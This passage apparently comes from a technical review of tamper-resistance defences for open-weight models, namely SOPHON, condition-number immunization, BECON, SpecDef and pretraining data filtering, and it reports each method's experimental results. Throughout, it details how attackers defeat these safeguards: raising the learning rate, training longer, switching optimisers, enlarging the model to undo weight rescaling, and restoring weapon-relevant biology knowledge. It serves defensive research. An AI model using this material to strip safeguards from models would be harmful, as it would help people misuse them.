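Hong and colleagues also used a hard network. VGG was the weakest of the five networks in SOPHON's own tests, and they used a version without batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range and makes training easier. They chose this version to match the original work on non-transferable learning.

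SOPHON's results also depend on the choice of datasets. Deng and colleagues used ImageNette as the authorised set, and their restricted sets had mostly different classes. In NTLBench, SOPHON must recognise horses in one collection and be unable to learn them in another, so its two loops pull the same features in opposite directions. On the benchmark's digit sets, where the styles differ more sharply, SOPHON did well before any attack, scoring 95.2% on authorised digits and 9.9% on restricted ones, against 97.7% and 56.0% for ordinary training.

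This last difficulty does not make the benchmark unfair. A provider who wants to block transfer to images of military trucks but allow it for lorries faces the same conflict, and a method that works only when the domains have little in common would be of limited use for a general encoder. All five methods also used the same network and epoch limit.

The benchmark omits two comparisons needed to judge how well SOPHON worked. The first is with a model trained from scratch on the same tenth of the data, which is SOPHON's own test of success. The second is with the ordinary model after the same fine-tuning. The 65.7% is the ordinary model's score without any fine-tuning, which would probably have raised it. SOPHON may therefore have reduced the attacker's accuracy, but the results do not show by how much.

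NTLBench alone would be weak evidence against a well-trained SOPHON, but its results are consistent with the long runs by Deng and colleagues, in which a properly trained version ended at 75.6% and 78.8%. Careful training seems to delay the recovery by thousands of steps but not prevent it.

Neither study tested a network close in size to a modern encoder. The largest network in either one has less than a hundredth as many parameters as the largest DINOv3 model. Each SOPHON cycle needs 150 simulated fine-tuning steps for a single repair step, and the repairs would have to preserve all of the encoder's abilities. SOPHON had only ten classes to preserve, whereas repairing DINOv3 could require training again on its 1.7 billion web images with the original self-supervised loss.

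### Longer rehearsals and other traps

Some of SOPHON's developers have since applied simulated fine-tuning to text-to-image generators. In *PATRONUS*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) report that their protected model still did not produce unsafe images after 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, while one earlier defence failed after about two steps and another after about ten. They claim resistance only "within a given budget", which is a more modest aim than making fine-tuning take as much work as training from scratch. It is also easier to check, because a provider can state the number of steps and others can test it.

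In *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, Sarker, Hakim and colleagues (2026) argue that defences that simulate only a few fine-tuning updates are weak because people who fine-tune models run thousands. Their method, CLAMP, tries to limit the attacker's progress throughout fine-tuning, not only at the start. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* keeps the idea of a hollow and also limits how much several fine-tuning steps can reduce the error on the restricted domain.

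*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method that does not need a list of restricted domains. The provider concentrates a language model's training in a small part of the network and keeps secret which part it is. Fine-tuning without this secret changes all the weights and tends to work poorly, while customers who have it can adapt the model normally. Applied to a vision encoder, the method would block the crop survey as well as the tank classifier unless the provider approved each user, and the provider would then face the same screening problem as Meta. The method also does not address users who probe an encoder without changing its weights.

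In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested four related defences, but not SOPHON, and found that the protection depended heavily on the real attacker resembling the simulated one.

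## Condition-number immunization: making fine-tuning on one task slow

SOPHON has to simulate fine-tuning because no formula gives the resulting weights. But when an attacker trains only a linear head, optimisation theory gives a formula for how fast training can go. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to design encoders that make a linear head learn slowly from restricted images but quickly from authorised ones.

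Two members of the team had introduced model immunization a year earlier with IMMA, a defence for text-to-image generators. IMMA's inner loop fine-tunes the generator on an unwanted concept, such as an artist's style, and its outer loop changes the released weights so that this fine-tuning works badly. IMMA did well in their tests, but they had no precise definition of an immunized model and did not know when one could exist. The 2025 work addresses both questions for a simple kind of model.

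### Curvature and the speed of training

Gradient descent lowers a loss by repeatedly moving the weights a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. How far it can safely move at each step depends on the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a single weight, the curvature is the second derivative of the loss. When there are many weights, the curvature differs between directions, and the Hessian, a square table of second derivatives, describes the curvature in every direction.

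A loss with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show the difficulty:

loss = ½ · (1000a² + b²)

The lowest point is at a = b = 0, and the curvature is 1,000 along a and 1 along b. If the step size is above 0.002, each step overshoots a = 0 by more than the last, and training diverges. At a step size of 0.001, a reaches zero in one step, but b shrinks by only 0.1% per step. The steep direction limits the step size, which makes progress along the shallow direction slow.

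The condition number, c, is the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature, here 1,000. For a loss that curves upwards in every direction, gradient descent with a suitable fixed step size satisfies

squared distance to the optimum after t steps ≤ (1 − 1/c)ᵗ × squared distance at the start.

At a condition number of 10, every step removes at least 10% of the squared distance, so halving it takes at most 7 steps. At 1,000, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.1% per step, and the limit rises to 693 steps. For large condition numbers, the limit is about 0.69 times the condition number.

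### How the encoder sets the curvature

In this analysis, the attacker trains a linear head on the encoder's features to reduce squared error. Changing the head's weights in some direction changes its predictions in proportion to the features' values along that direction, so the curvature of the error in that direction is proportional to the average square of those values. If one feature has values around 10 and another, unrelated feature has values around 0.1, the two curvatures differ by a factor of 10,000. Making some of the encoder's features very large and others very small can therefore slow the head's training.

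In the linear case, the encoder multiplies each picture by a matrix θ. If X is a table with one restricted picture per row, the Hessian is, apart from a constant factor,

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX.

This formula does not include the labels, so the condition number is the same whether the attacker wants to name types of military vehicle or sort damaged tanks from intact ones. This makes the defence broader than one that targets a single labelled task, but it also means that training on restricted pictures is not slow for every set of labels. If the large features separate tanks from howitzers, the head can learn the difference quickly without the small ones.

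Zheng and colleagues call a linear encoder immunized if it meets three conditions. The condition number for the restricted task must be much larger with the encoder's features than with the raw data, the condition number for the authorised task must be no larger than with the raw data, and performance on the authorised task must stay about the same. An invertible encoder meets the last condition exactly, because a head can undo any invertible mixing of the features.

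An invertible linear encoder discards no information, so the best possible head for the restricted task, classifying tanks, is also as accurate after immunization as before. The defence only makes gradient descent take longer to find that head. EncoderLock, by contrast, is designed to remove the differences between vehicles from the features.

The definition also includes only the restricted task and the authorised task. It places no requirements on admissible domains, and the experiments do not include any.

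### Two regularisers

A regulariser is a term that a developer adds to a training loss to favour some property of the model. The condition number itself is hard to train on because it can jump when the weights change slightly, so Zheng and colleagues used two smoother stand-ins. They took one from earlier work on numerical stability and designed the other themselves. If s stands for the curvatures in the Hessian's main directions, the terms are

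authorised term = ½ · (largest s² − average s²)

restricted term = 2 / (average s² − smallest s²).

If two directions have curvatures of 3 and 1, the average squared curvature is 5, so the authorised term is 2 and the restricted term is 0.5. With curvatures of 9 and 1, the terms are 20 and 0.05. Lowering the authorised term makes the curvatures more similar, while lowering the restricted term makes them more different. Training minimises a weighted sum of both terms and E_auth, the ordinary error on authorised data.

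Zheng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough step on either regulariser alone moves its condition number in the intended direction. They acknowledge that the guarantee may not hold when training combines all three terms, so a provider has to find weights that balance the terms.

### When the data allow it

Both tasks share one encoder, so whether immunization can work depends on how their data differ. Zheng and colleagues argue that if the two datasets vary most in the same directions, ranked in the same order by amount of variation, no encoder can make one condition number high and the other low.

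That condition is too strict. For example, suppose the average squared values along two directions are 100 and 1 in the authorised data, and 2 and 1 in the restricted data. Both datasets vary most along the first direction. An encoder that shrinks that direction tenfold divides its squared values by 100, so the authorised averages become 1 and 1 and the restricted ones become 0.02 and 1. The authorised condition number falls from 100 to 1, while the restricted one rises from 2 to 50.

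In the linear case, the gap an encoder can create between the two condition numbers is limited by how much the ratio of restricted to authorised values changes across directions. In the example, the restricted value is 2% of the authorised one along the first direction and 100% along the second. The ratio changes by a factor of 50, so no encoder can make the restricted condition number more than 50 times the authorised one. If the restricted data vary in the same proportions as the authorised data, the factor is 1 and the two condition numbers are always equal.

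The overlap between military and civilian images is a problem here too. Pictures of army trucks and civilian trucks probably vary in much the same ways, so a linear encoder can do little to slow one task without slowing the other. A non-linear encoder does not have this limit, because it can treat two kinds of picture differently even when their raw pixels vary alike.

### Experiments with linear encoders

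Zheng and colleagues introduced the relative immunization ratio to compare methods. It is the factor by which the encoder multiplies the restricted task's condition number, divided by the factor by which it multiplies the authorised task's. A successful method should score far above 1.

The first test used tabular data on house sales, with 79 features per house. The authorised task was to predict the lot size of houses outside low-density residential zones, and the restricted task was to predict the sale price of houses inside them. The second test used ten two-way classification tasks made from the MNIST digits, and covered all 90 ordered pairs of an authorised and a restricted task. The table gives the change in each condition number relative to the raw data.

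| Method | House sales: restricted | House sales: authorised | House sales: ratio | MNIST: restricted | MNIST: authorised | MNIST: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both regularisers | ×18.9 | ×0.053 | 356 | ×6.3 | ×0.15 | 70 |
| Training on the condition numbers directly | ×1.5 | ×0.016 | 93 | ×3.2 | ×0.76 | 70 |
| Restricted regulariser only | ×90.0 | ×72.4 | 1.2 | ×14.8 | ×8.7 | 1.9 |
| IMMA | ×7.1 | ×3.5 | 2.0 | ×4.5 | ×2.8 | 1.8 |

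The regularisers succeeded on all 90 digit pairs. Training on the condition numbers directly reached the same average but failed on 32 pairs, and its results varied widely between runs. The restricted regulariser alone made the restricted task hardest, but it made the authorised task almost as hard on the house data, so the second regulariser is needed.

The ratio overstates how much the defence hinders an attacker. On the house data the ratio is 356, but the condition number the attacker faces is only 19 times as large. The remaining factor of about 19 comes from making the authorised task faster, which does not hinder the attacker.

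### Experiments with deep networks

Zheng and colleagues then applied the method to two networks already trained on ImageNet, ResNet-18 and a base-size vision transformer, although their theory does not cover non-linear encoders. ImageNet was the authorised task. The restricted task was either Stanford Cars, with 16,185 pictures of 196 car models, or Country211, in which a classifier must identify the country where a photo was taken. The paper's appendix describes Country211 as satellite images, but its pictures come from a collection of users' photos.

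Identifying car models is a reasonable civilian counterpart to identifying types of tank. The table compares each immunized network with the original, using averages over three runs.

| Network and restricted set | Restricted condition number | Authorised condition number | Relative immunization ratio | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Cars | ×2.4 | ×0.70 | 3.5 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
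| ResNet-18, Country211 | ×3.3 | ×0.40 | 8.7 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, Cars | ×7.9 | ×0.32 | 34.5 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, Country211 | ×20.9 | ×0.70 | 41.3 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

In probing tests on Stanford Cars, heads trained on the immunized networks learned more slowly than heads trained on networks from any competing method. The effect was larger for the transformer, which also lost no accuracy on the authorised task.

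The extra training probably explains much of the change in accuracy. With Cars as the restricted set, every method tested, including those that failed to immunize either network, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by more than four points and slightly raised the transformer's.

The measured condition numbers are also approximate. To save memory, the team computed them on groups of 100 pictures and averaged the results over 20 groups. A group of 100 pictures can span at most 100 directions, but ResNet-18 has 512 features and the transformer has 768. The measurement may therefore miss the shallowest directions in the full dataset. The formula assumes squared error, whereas classification heads usually train on cross-entropy, whose curvature also depends on the head's predictions.

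The method needs far less computation than SOPHON. It took two or three passes through the restricted images and changed only the last two convolutional blocks of ResNet-18 or the last block of the transformer. The Hessian for a head stays manageable even for a large encoder, since 4,096 features give a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix. But the earlier blocks keep their original weights, and the experiments cover only heads trained on the final features.

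### Why a slow bound does not prove slow training

The convergence formula gives an upper bound on the remaining distance, so training can be faster than it guarantees. In the two-weight example, suppose training starts 1 away from the optimum along the steep direction and 0.01 away along the shallow one. A single step removes all the error along the steep direction, and the squared distance falls from about 1 to about 0.0001. With the condition number still at 1,000, the bound guaranteed a reduction of only 0.1%.

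A team based at Monash University made this objection the starting point for a new defence, BECON. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, derived a lower bound to go with the upper one. For small step sizes η, it implies

remaining loss ≥ (1 − 1/c)ᵗ · initial loss − (η/2) · G,

where both losses are measured from the lowest achievable value and G is a weighted sum of the squared gradients along the way. A large condition number keeps the first term from shrinking quickly. But if the gradients are large, the subtracted term can cancel it, and the bound no longer rules out fast training. The defender therefore also needs the gradients on restricted data to be small, so that the released model sits on a plateau where the loss hardly slopes.

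Nguyen and colleagues point out that when the shallowest curvature is close to zero, the gradient can be small even far from the loss's lowest point. This matters because a small gradient often means that training has almost finished, which is the opposite of what a defender wants. Before any attack, their protected language model was no more harmful than an ordinary one, with 0.67% of its answers to malicious prompts judged harmful, compared with 0.81% for the ordinary model.

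### The plateau term

BECON creates the plateau by testing a single step of harmful training. It computes the gradient on harmful examples, moves the weights a fixed distance ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss, and measures how much that loss falls. For a short step,

fall in harmful loss ≈ ρ × length of the gradient.

For example, with a step of 0.1 and a gradient of length 2, the loss would fall by about 0.2. BECON adds this fall to the training loss, so training shrinks the gradient that an attacker would follow. BECON gives the most weight to the examples whose loss changes most.

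BECON also needs a substitute for the condition number, because the full Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. It splits each batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes one gradient per group. It uses the largest and smallest squared gradients as proxies for the largest and smallest curvatures, and training widens the gap between them. A further term trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

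The theory has gaps when applied to real models. It assumes a loss that curves upwards in every direction and gradient descent on the whole dataset at once, and neither assumption holds for a language model. The lower bound depends on the gradients along the attacker's whole path, but the plateau term controls them only near the released weights, so an attacker who gets off the plateau may find a steep slope beyond it.

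### What BECON achieved on language models

All of BECON's main experiments use language models, so they test the argument but do not show that it holds for vision encoders. In the first set, a customer sends a fine-tuning service 1,000 examples, a fifth of them harmful. A moderation model then judges the fine-tuned model's answers to 699 malicious prompts. The table gives the share of answers judged harmful for Meta's Llama-2-7B when the other 800 examples come from film reviews, news articles or school mathematics problems.

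| Defence | Film reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3% | 34.6% | 23.9% |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues, adapted | 38.6% | 38.0% | 27.8% |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5% | 13.6% | 20.1% |
| BECON, plateau term only | 13.1% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| BECON, complete | 11.2% | 13.6% | 3.7% |

The adapted version of Zheng and colleagues' method did worse than no special defence. They designed the original for probing a vision encoder, so this result is weak evidence of how well it works in that setting.

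The results only partly support the case for plateaus. On the mathematics data, the plateau term had a much larger effect than the condition-number terms, and combining them helped a lot. On the news data, adding the plateau term did not lower the score. The substitute for the condition number also shrinks some gradients directly, so the experiment does not cleanly separate the effect of plateaus from that of conditioning.

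The second set is closer to the open-weights setting because the attacker trains on harmful examples alone and chooses how long to train. Booster, an earlier defence, also limits how much one training step on harmful examples can lower the loss, but it has no condition-number term.

| Share of answers judged harmful | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
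| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 50.2% | 52.5% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 48.8% | 51.9% |

Both defences worked well for 10 epochs but had largely failed by 50. Larger training steps had a similar effect, raising BECON's score to about 55%. Two other defences ended at a similar level. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it, and they link this to a general limit that Rosati and colleagues proved for defences based on curvature alone. Booster's scores suggest that enlarging the condition number added little against an attacker who trained for longer.

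BECON held up better when the attacker had little data. After five epochs of training all the weights on 100 harmful examples, 5.9% of answers were harmful. This is encouraging for the running example, where the attacker has only a few hundred pictures, but the training lasted only about 35 steps if the batch size was the same as in the other tests.

The protection also reduced some general abilities. Accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on a set of school science questions and from 59.0% to 55.3% on a test of everyday reasoning, while the score on a test of truthfulness rose from 38.9% to 42.5%. The protected model could still learn harmless tasks, though it did slightly worse on mathematics.

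### What slowness is worth

How much a slowdown helps depends on how much compute each training step takes. If fine-tuning a large language model takes a week on rented hardware, making it ten times slower could put it beyond a small group's budget. The same factor hardly matters for training a linear head on stored features, which took Bensaid and colleagues 0.1 seconds per dataset. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the condition number, the 21-fold increase measured on the vision transformer would raise that to about two seconds. Training such a head would have to become more than two billion times slower to use as much compute as the final training run of DINOv3's largest model.

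Li and colleagues retested the method with 50 epochs of probing. On a ResNet-18 immunized against Stanford Cars, the head reached 28.1% accuracy, compared with 33.0% on the original network. On a network immunized against a set of flower pictures, no delay remained, and the head reached 78.7%, compared with 78.1% on the original. Both this protection and IMMA's weakened further under other training settings.

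The bound covers only fitting a head by gradient descent with a fixed step size. Since the method does not aim to remove information from the features, the theory does not limit the accuracy that a patient attacker can eventually reach. To report the strength of such a defence, a provider would need to give the attacker's accuracy after long training as well as the condition number.

A modest delay may still be enough in what Rosati and colleagues call the safety regime, where users who see poor accuracy after a few epochs may never discover that longer training would have worked.

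## SpecDef: a stronger way to slow fine-tuning, and the proof of its limit

Zheng and colleagues shaped an encoder's features so that a head on top of them would train slowly. Rosati and colleagues aimed to slow training of the whole network. Their method, SpecDef (spectral deformation), rewrites some of a model's weights before release. The model's outputs stay the same, but the model breaks when someone fine-tunes it in the usual way. They also prove that an informed attacker can get past any defence of this type, and they work out what resources that takes.

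### Why they chose curvature

The argument starts from a classical guarantee for the best training methods that use only gradients. On a loss that curves upwards everywhere, such a method comes within ε of the lowest possible loss after about

√(2 · L · d² / ε) steps,

where L is the steepest curvature and d is the distance from the released weights to a solution. A defender can therefore try to raise d or L. A defender can also try to leave the model in a hollow of the loss from which training never reaches a good solution, which is roughly what SOPHON attempts.

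Rosati and colleagues reject the hollow for three reasons. Theory suggests that bad hollows are rare in deep networks and may not exist, finding one can take an infeasible amount of computation, and training with added noise can escape it. These are reasons to doubt a permanent trap, but they don't rule out a delay, since SOPHON still resisted fine-tuning for about 2,500 steps.

They reject moving the weights farther from good solutions because a pre-trained model already lies close to good solutions for most new tasks, which is why people fine-tune it. Earlier methods based on this approach did not work.

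They also doubt that flattening the loss would help, since a flat loss lets the attacker take larger steps. Nguyen and colleagues designed BECON around a flat region of the loss, and larger steps did weaken it.

That leaves L, and raising it 10,000-fold multiplies the number of steps in the formula by 100. But like the bound behind condition-number immunization, the formula doesn't rule out faster training. SpecDef relies more directly on overshooting, because gradient descent diverges when its step size exceeds 2/L. If L is large enough, the only steps that avoid divergence are so small that they are lost when the computer rounds the weights. Rosati and colleagues put the smallest usable learning rate at about 0.000001 for many language models.

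### Scaling one number and compensating with another

Changing a model's weights can break training without changing the model's outputs. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a · b · x. If a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x. Multiplying a by 1,000 and dividing b by 1,000 gives a = 2,000 and b = 0.003, and the output is still 6x.

Now suppose someone wants an output of 7 when x = 1 and takes one training step on the squared error with a step size of 0.01. In the original model, a moves to 2.03 and b to 3.02, and the output rises from 6 to 6.13. In the rescaled model, the gradient for b is 1,000 times larger, because b now multiplies 2,000. So b jumps from 0.003 to about 20, the output becomes roughly 40,000, and the next step moves it even further from 7.

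A much smaller step size would still work in this example. But in a real network, steps small enough for the rescaled weights would barely change most of the other weights.

Each weight matrix in a network stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a chosen factor and adds a layer next to each matrix that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. In the main experiments, it did this to the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers.

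Rosati and colleagues prove that this raises the curvature. In a network with several layers, parts of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, are products of matrices that include a weight matrix from a layer in between. From this they derive

steepest curvature ≥ s₁ · s₂ · s₃ · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

Here s₂ is the largest singular value of the chosen weight matrix, s₁ and s₃ come from the factors on either side of it, and the two angles measure how well the directions of neighbouring factors line up. If either pair of directions is at right angles, its cosine is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Scaling many singular values in several layers makes this less likely.

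SpecDef needs no training and no restricted data. Changing ten layers of GPT-OSS-20b, an OpenAI language model with about 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on four general language tests changed by no more than a point.

### Ten earlier defences retested

Rosati and colleagues also retested ten earlier defences on WMDP-bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Nine of the defences were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that developers had altered to suppress this knowledge. For the tenth, developers had filtered the knowledge out of the training data. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model to restore the knowledge, with three runs at each learning rate, and counted the steps until it answered more than 60% of the questions correctly. The table shows three of the five learning rates.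 It also gives the final score where the average fell short of 60%.

| Defence | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 | Learning rate 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Llama) | 93 steps | 30 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| RR | 300 (59.5%) | 33 | 23 |
| RMU | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 510 (46.8%) | 40 | 33 |
| SimNPO | 510 (49.9%) | 63 | 30 |
| NPO | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 46 |
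| NPO-SAM | 510 (45.6%) | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 510 (44.4%) | 223 (57.4%) | 50 |

At every learning rate from 0.000005 up, the nine altered models recovered, usually within tens of steps. GradDiff was a partial exception at 0.000005, where its average of 57.4% means that at least one run fell short. Only the data-filtered model clearly resisted fine-tuning at a higher rate, and it too failed to resist at the highest.

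Someone who tested only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that seven of the nine altered models resisted fine-tuning. An attacker can change the learning rate by editing one number, so a defence that works at only one learning rate gives little protection even against a casual user.

SOPHON was not among the ten. The most similar method tested was TAR, which also simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. TAR resisted fine-tuning longer than most, but at a learning rate of 0.000005 it lasted only 126 steps.

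### How SpecDef did

Rosati and colleagues then applied SpecDef to the ELM model. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run diverged within about ten steps at all five learning rates, and final scores were between 17% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. They count a run as diverged when perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, has doubled. They also count a collapsed model as a successful defence, which is reasonable if the aim is to deny the attacker a useful result, but the attacker loses only a copy and can start again from the released weights.

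How large the multiplier must be depends on the task. When the team trained Llama to give harmful answers, a multiplier of 10,000 did not make every run diverge, and it took a million to do so at every learning rate. A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker. GPT-OSS-20b needed 580 steps to reach the target without SpecDef, but with a multiplier of 1,000 it averaged 67% after 16 steps. A provider would therefore have to test the multiplier on the tasks it worried about.

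The team also tested three optimisers that an attacker might try first, all of which adjust their steps to the curvature or to the geometry of the weights. Muon, the most effective, still made some progress at a multiplier of 10,000, but all its runs diverged at 100,000.

The only test with images used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. An earlier method had removed most of the model's ability to produce nudity, and the attacker fine-tuned the model to restore it. The test compared SpecDef with IMMA, the defence that simulates such fine-tuning, and used a detector to count nudity in 205 generated images.

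| Version of Stable Diffusion | Nudity detections | Pictures with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 346 | 205 |
| After the removal | 59 | 32 |
| After the removal and fine-tuning, unprotected | 311 | 119 |
| The same, protected by IMMA | 128 | 62 |
| The same, protected by SpecDef | 0 | 0 |

The zero probably overstates the protection, most likely because the fine-tuned generator no longer produced recognisable pictures. The model still produced 59 detections before any fine-tuning, and an attacker trying to increase nudity should not end up with less of it. In a second test, attackers tried to restore the style of Van Gogh. IMMA failed within 10 passes through the training pictures, while SpecDef lasted for all 50.

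An independent group, Karatzikos, Vasilopoulou and colleagues (2026), later tested the lock on a model of DNA sequences in *Safeguarding open-weight genomic foundation models through weight locking*. The usual safeguard for such models is to leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but anyone can add them back by fine-tuning. The group report that ordinary full fine-tuning made the locked model worse at predicting how dangerous a virus is and which hosts it infects. An informed attacker regained the ability to predict danger, but needed more computing power.

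### The limit, stated as a cost

Rosati and colleagues' theorem predicts that second result. It concerns an attacker who has the weights and understands the kind of defence in them, and it makes two main assumptions. The values in the data must have a maximum size, which holds for pictures because software scales pixel values to a fixed range. The parts of the network between the weight matrices, such as activation functions, must not greatly magnify differences in their input, and their slopes must not change too sharply. Under further technical conditions, the theorem extends to attention and the other components of a transformer.

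Given these assumptions, the only way to raise the curvature without limit while keeping the outputs the same is to change the weight matrices. An attacker can undo such a change by accepting a larger model. If the largest singular value is M, a model about k times as large is enough to bring it down to

M^(1/k).

When M is a million, the attacker can bring the value down to 100 with a model three times as large. If the defender squares M to a trillion, the attacker needs a model six times as large to reach 100. The defender's multiplier therefore has to grow enormously to force a modest increase in the size of the attacker's model, and at some point the computer can no longer represent the numbers accurately.

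Rosati and colleagues measured how much larger a language model of 360 million parameters had to become to restore normal training after SpecDef was applied to all its layers, which had already more than doubled its size. The model had to be about four times larger again at a multiplier of 100,000, six times at a million and ten times at ten million. In their most detailed example, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a good consumer graphics card could handle. If the ratios held for encoders, a tenfold increase would turn the 304-million-parameter DINOv3 into a model of about 3 billion parameters, less than half the size of the largest DINOv3. The largest one would grow to about 70 billion, which would be a real obstacle for a small group, but such a group could use a smaller encoder instead.

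The theorem gives an amount of computation that is enough for the attacker to succeed, but less may suffice. Rosati and colleagues think more efficient attacks are unlikely in general, but they acknowledge that SpecDef in its present form is not secure, because they made no attempt to hide the changes. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, by Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026), argues that an informed attacker can detect and reverse simple rescalings of this kind with negligible computation. If so, the fourfold to tenfold figures apply only to a version with better-hidden changes, which nobody has built yet.

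Weight changes that don't affect a model's outputs can also speed up its training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the weights of a small language model that had unlearned a skill, without changing its outputs. In a single comparison, the rewritten model relearned the skill in 25 steps instead of 280.

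The theorem applies directly to methods that raise curvature through the weights and keep the outputs the same. It is less clear how many other defences it covers. Rosati and colleagues extend the conclusion to any method that works by making training on unwanted data take longer, which would include SOPHON and condition-number immunization. This extension depends on their case against traps and distance, which they argue from earlier research but do not prove. The theorem does not apply to defences that remove information from the features, as EncoderLock tries to do, or that keep the weights on a server.

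Sakamoto and colleagues try to get around the limit by making each training step use more resources. They replace parts of a language model with deep, narrow networks that compute nearly the same outputs. Using the model takes about as much memory as before, but training it takes far more, because training has to store the result of every layer. None of the attacks they tried, including training ordinary parts to replace the altered ones, brought the resources needed for adaptation back down. Their threat model excludes anyone with the resources to distil the whole model.

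### What this would mean for a vision encoder

The main experiments cover language models and an image generator, but no vision encoder or military images. The theory covers transformers, so SpecDef would probably make ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv3 diverge too, but the right multiplier and the effect on DINOv3's features are unknown.

A bigger problem is that SpecDef slows fine-tuning on everything by design, so it can't restrict one domain and leave the rest open. *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, a workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes a lock that should prevent training on any later task. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could tie the effect to particular kinds of data. Several of them took up this idea in July 2026 in *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*. Rosati, Carbo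 and colleagues group that study with work whose guarantees depend on specified assumptions about the attack.

Probing is a third gap, and it may matter most for this subject. SpecDef leaves the features unchanged, so it does not hinder a probe. The curvature theorem doesn't help here either. Rosati and colleagues note that it does not cover ordinary linear regression, whose curvature depends only on the input data, which for a probe are the encoder's features.

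In the TNO experiment, a defense that completely blocked fine-tuning would still have left the team with its probe, which was about nine points less accurate than the fine-tuned model in clear conditions and further behind in simulated snow.

### Whether friction is worth having

Rosati and colleagues accept that their method would not stop a state from developing weapons, but argue that it is still useful in the safety regime, where there is no adversary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives them some support by noting that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sets a higher standard for open weights, which SpecDef does not meet because it requires safeguards to survive deliberate fine-tuning.

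The case for friction is stronger for chatbots than for encoders. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on harmless customer letters can accidentally weaken its refusals, and a lock would prevent that, but people rarely build a howitzer classifier by accident. The casual misuser is more likely to be a hobbyist or a small firm that wants the classifier but won't put much work into it. Such a user would notice a collapse within ten steps and could then train a head or download another encoder, both of which are easier than defeating the lock.

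Sakamoto and colleagues also point out that only one person has to defeat a lock, because that person can then share the unlocked model for everyone else to download. The 2025 workshop paper on SpecDef points to a possible answer by comparing training locks with digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music. Anti-circumvention laws can forbid people to break such locks even when the locks are weak. A similar rule for model weights might deter a company from using an unlocked copy, but it would do little to stop users who already ignore licences.

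## Filtering the training data and keeping the encoder on a server

Most of the defences so far start from an encoder that can already tell military vehicles apart, and try to remove that ability or make it hard to use. A provider can also leave military pictures out of the training data, or keep the encoder's weights on its own server and give customers only the features.

### Filtering text

The best evidence for filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. They expected knowledge a model had never learned to be harder to bring out than knowledge that later training had suppressed.

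The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, which another language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics. About 92% of documents contain too few of these words to need further checking. A small classifier then determines which of the rest to drop. It used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The strictest version omits the classifier and drops everything the blocklist catches, 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. The classifier would have kept nearly half of the documents dropped from the final phase, so the strict filter also removes a lot of harmless text. Even so, the filtered models did no worse on tests of unrelated knowledge.

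They also withstood about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text, more than ten times as much as the other defences O'Brien and colleagues compared could withstand. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

The filtered model did less well when Rosati and colleagues retested it in 2026. At the highest learning rate, it reached the 60% target after about 126 steps, compared with 10 for an ordinary Llama model and 20 to 66 for the nine altered models. At a third of that rate, it was still at 47.6% after 510 steps, while every other model had reached the target within about 70. Filtering was therefore the strongest of the ten earlier defences, but at the highest rate it lasted only about twice as long as the next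 best.

The comparison is imperfect because the filtered model was not a Llama. Even the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained answered only about half of the questions correctly, so it too would have needed fine-tuning to reach 60%, and the retest does not report how much. O'Brien and colleagues also left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, whereas the retest appears to have used the full set, on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Some of the quick improvement may therefore have come from learning such tricks.

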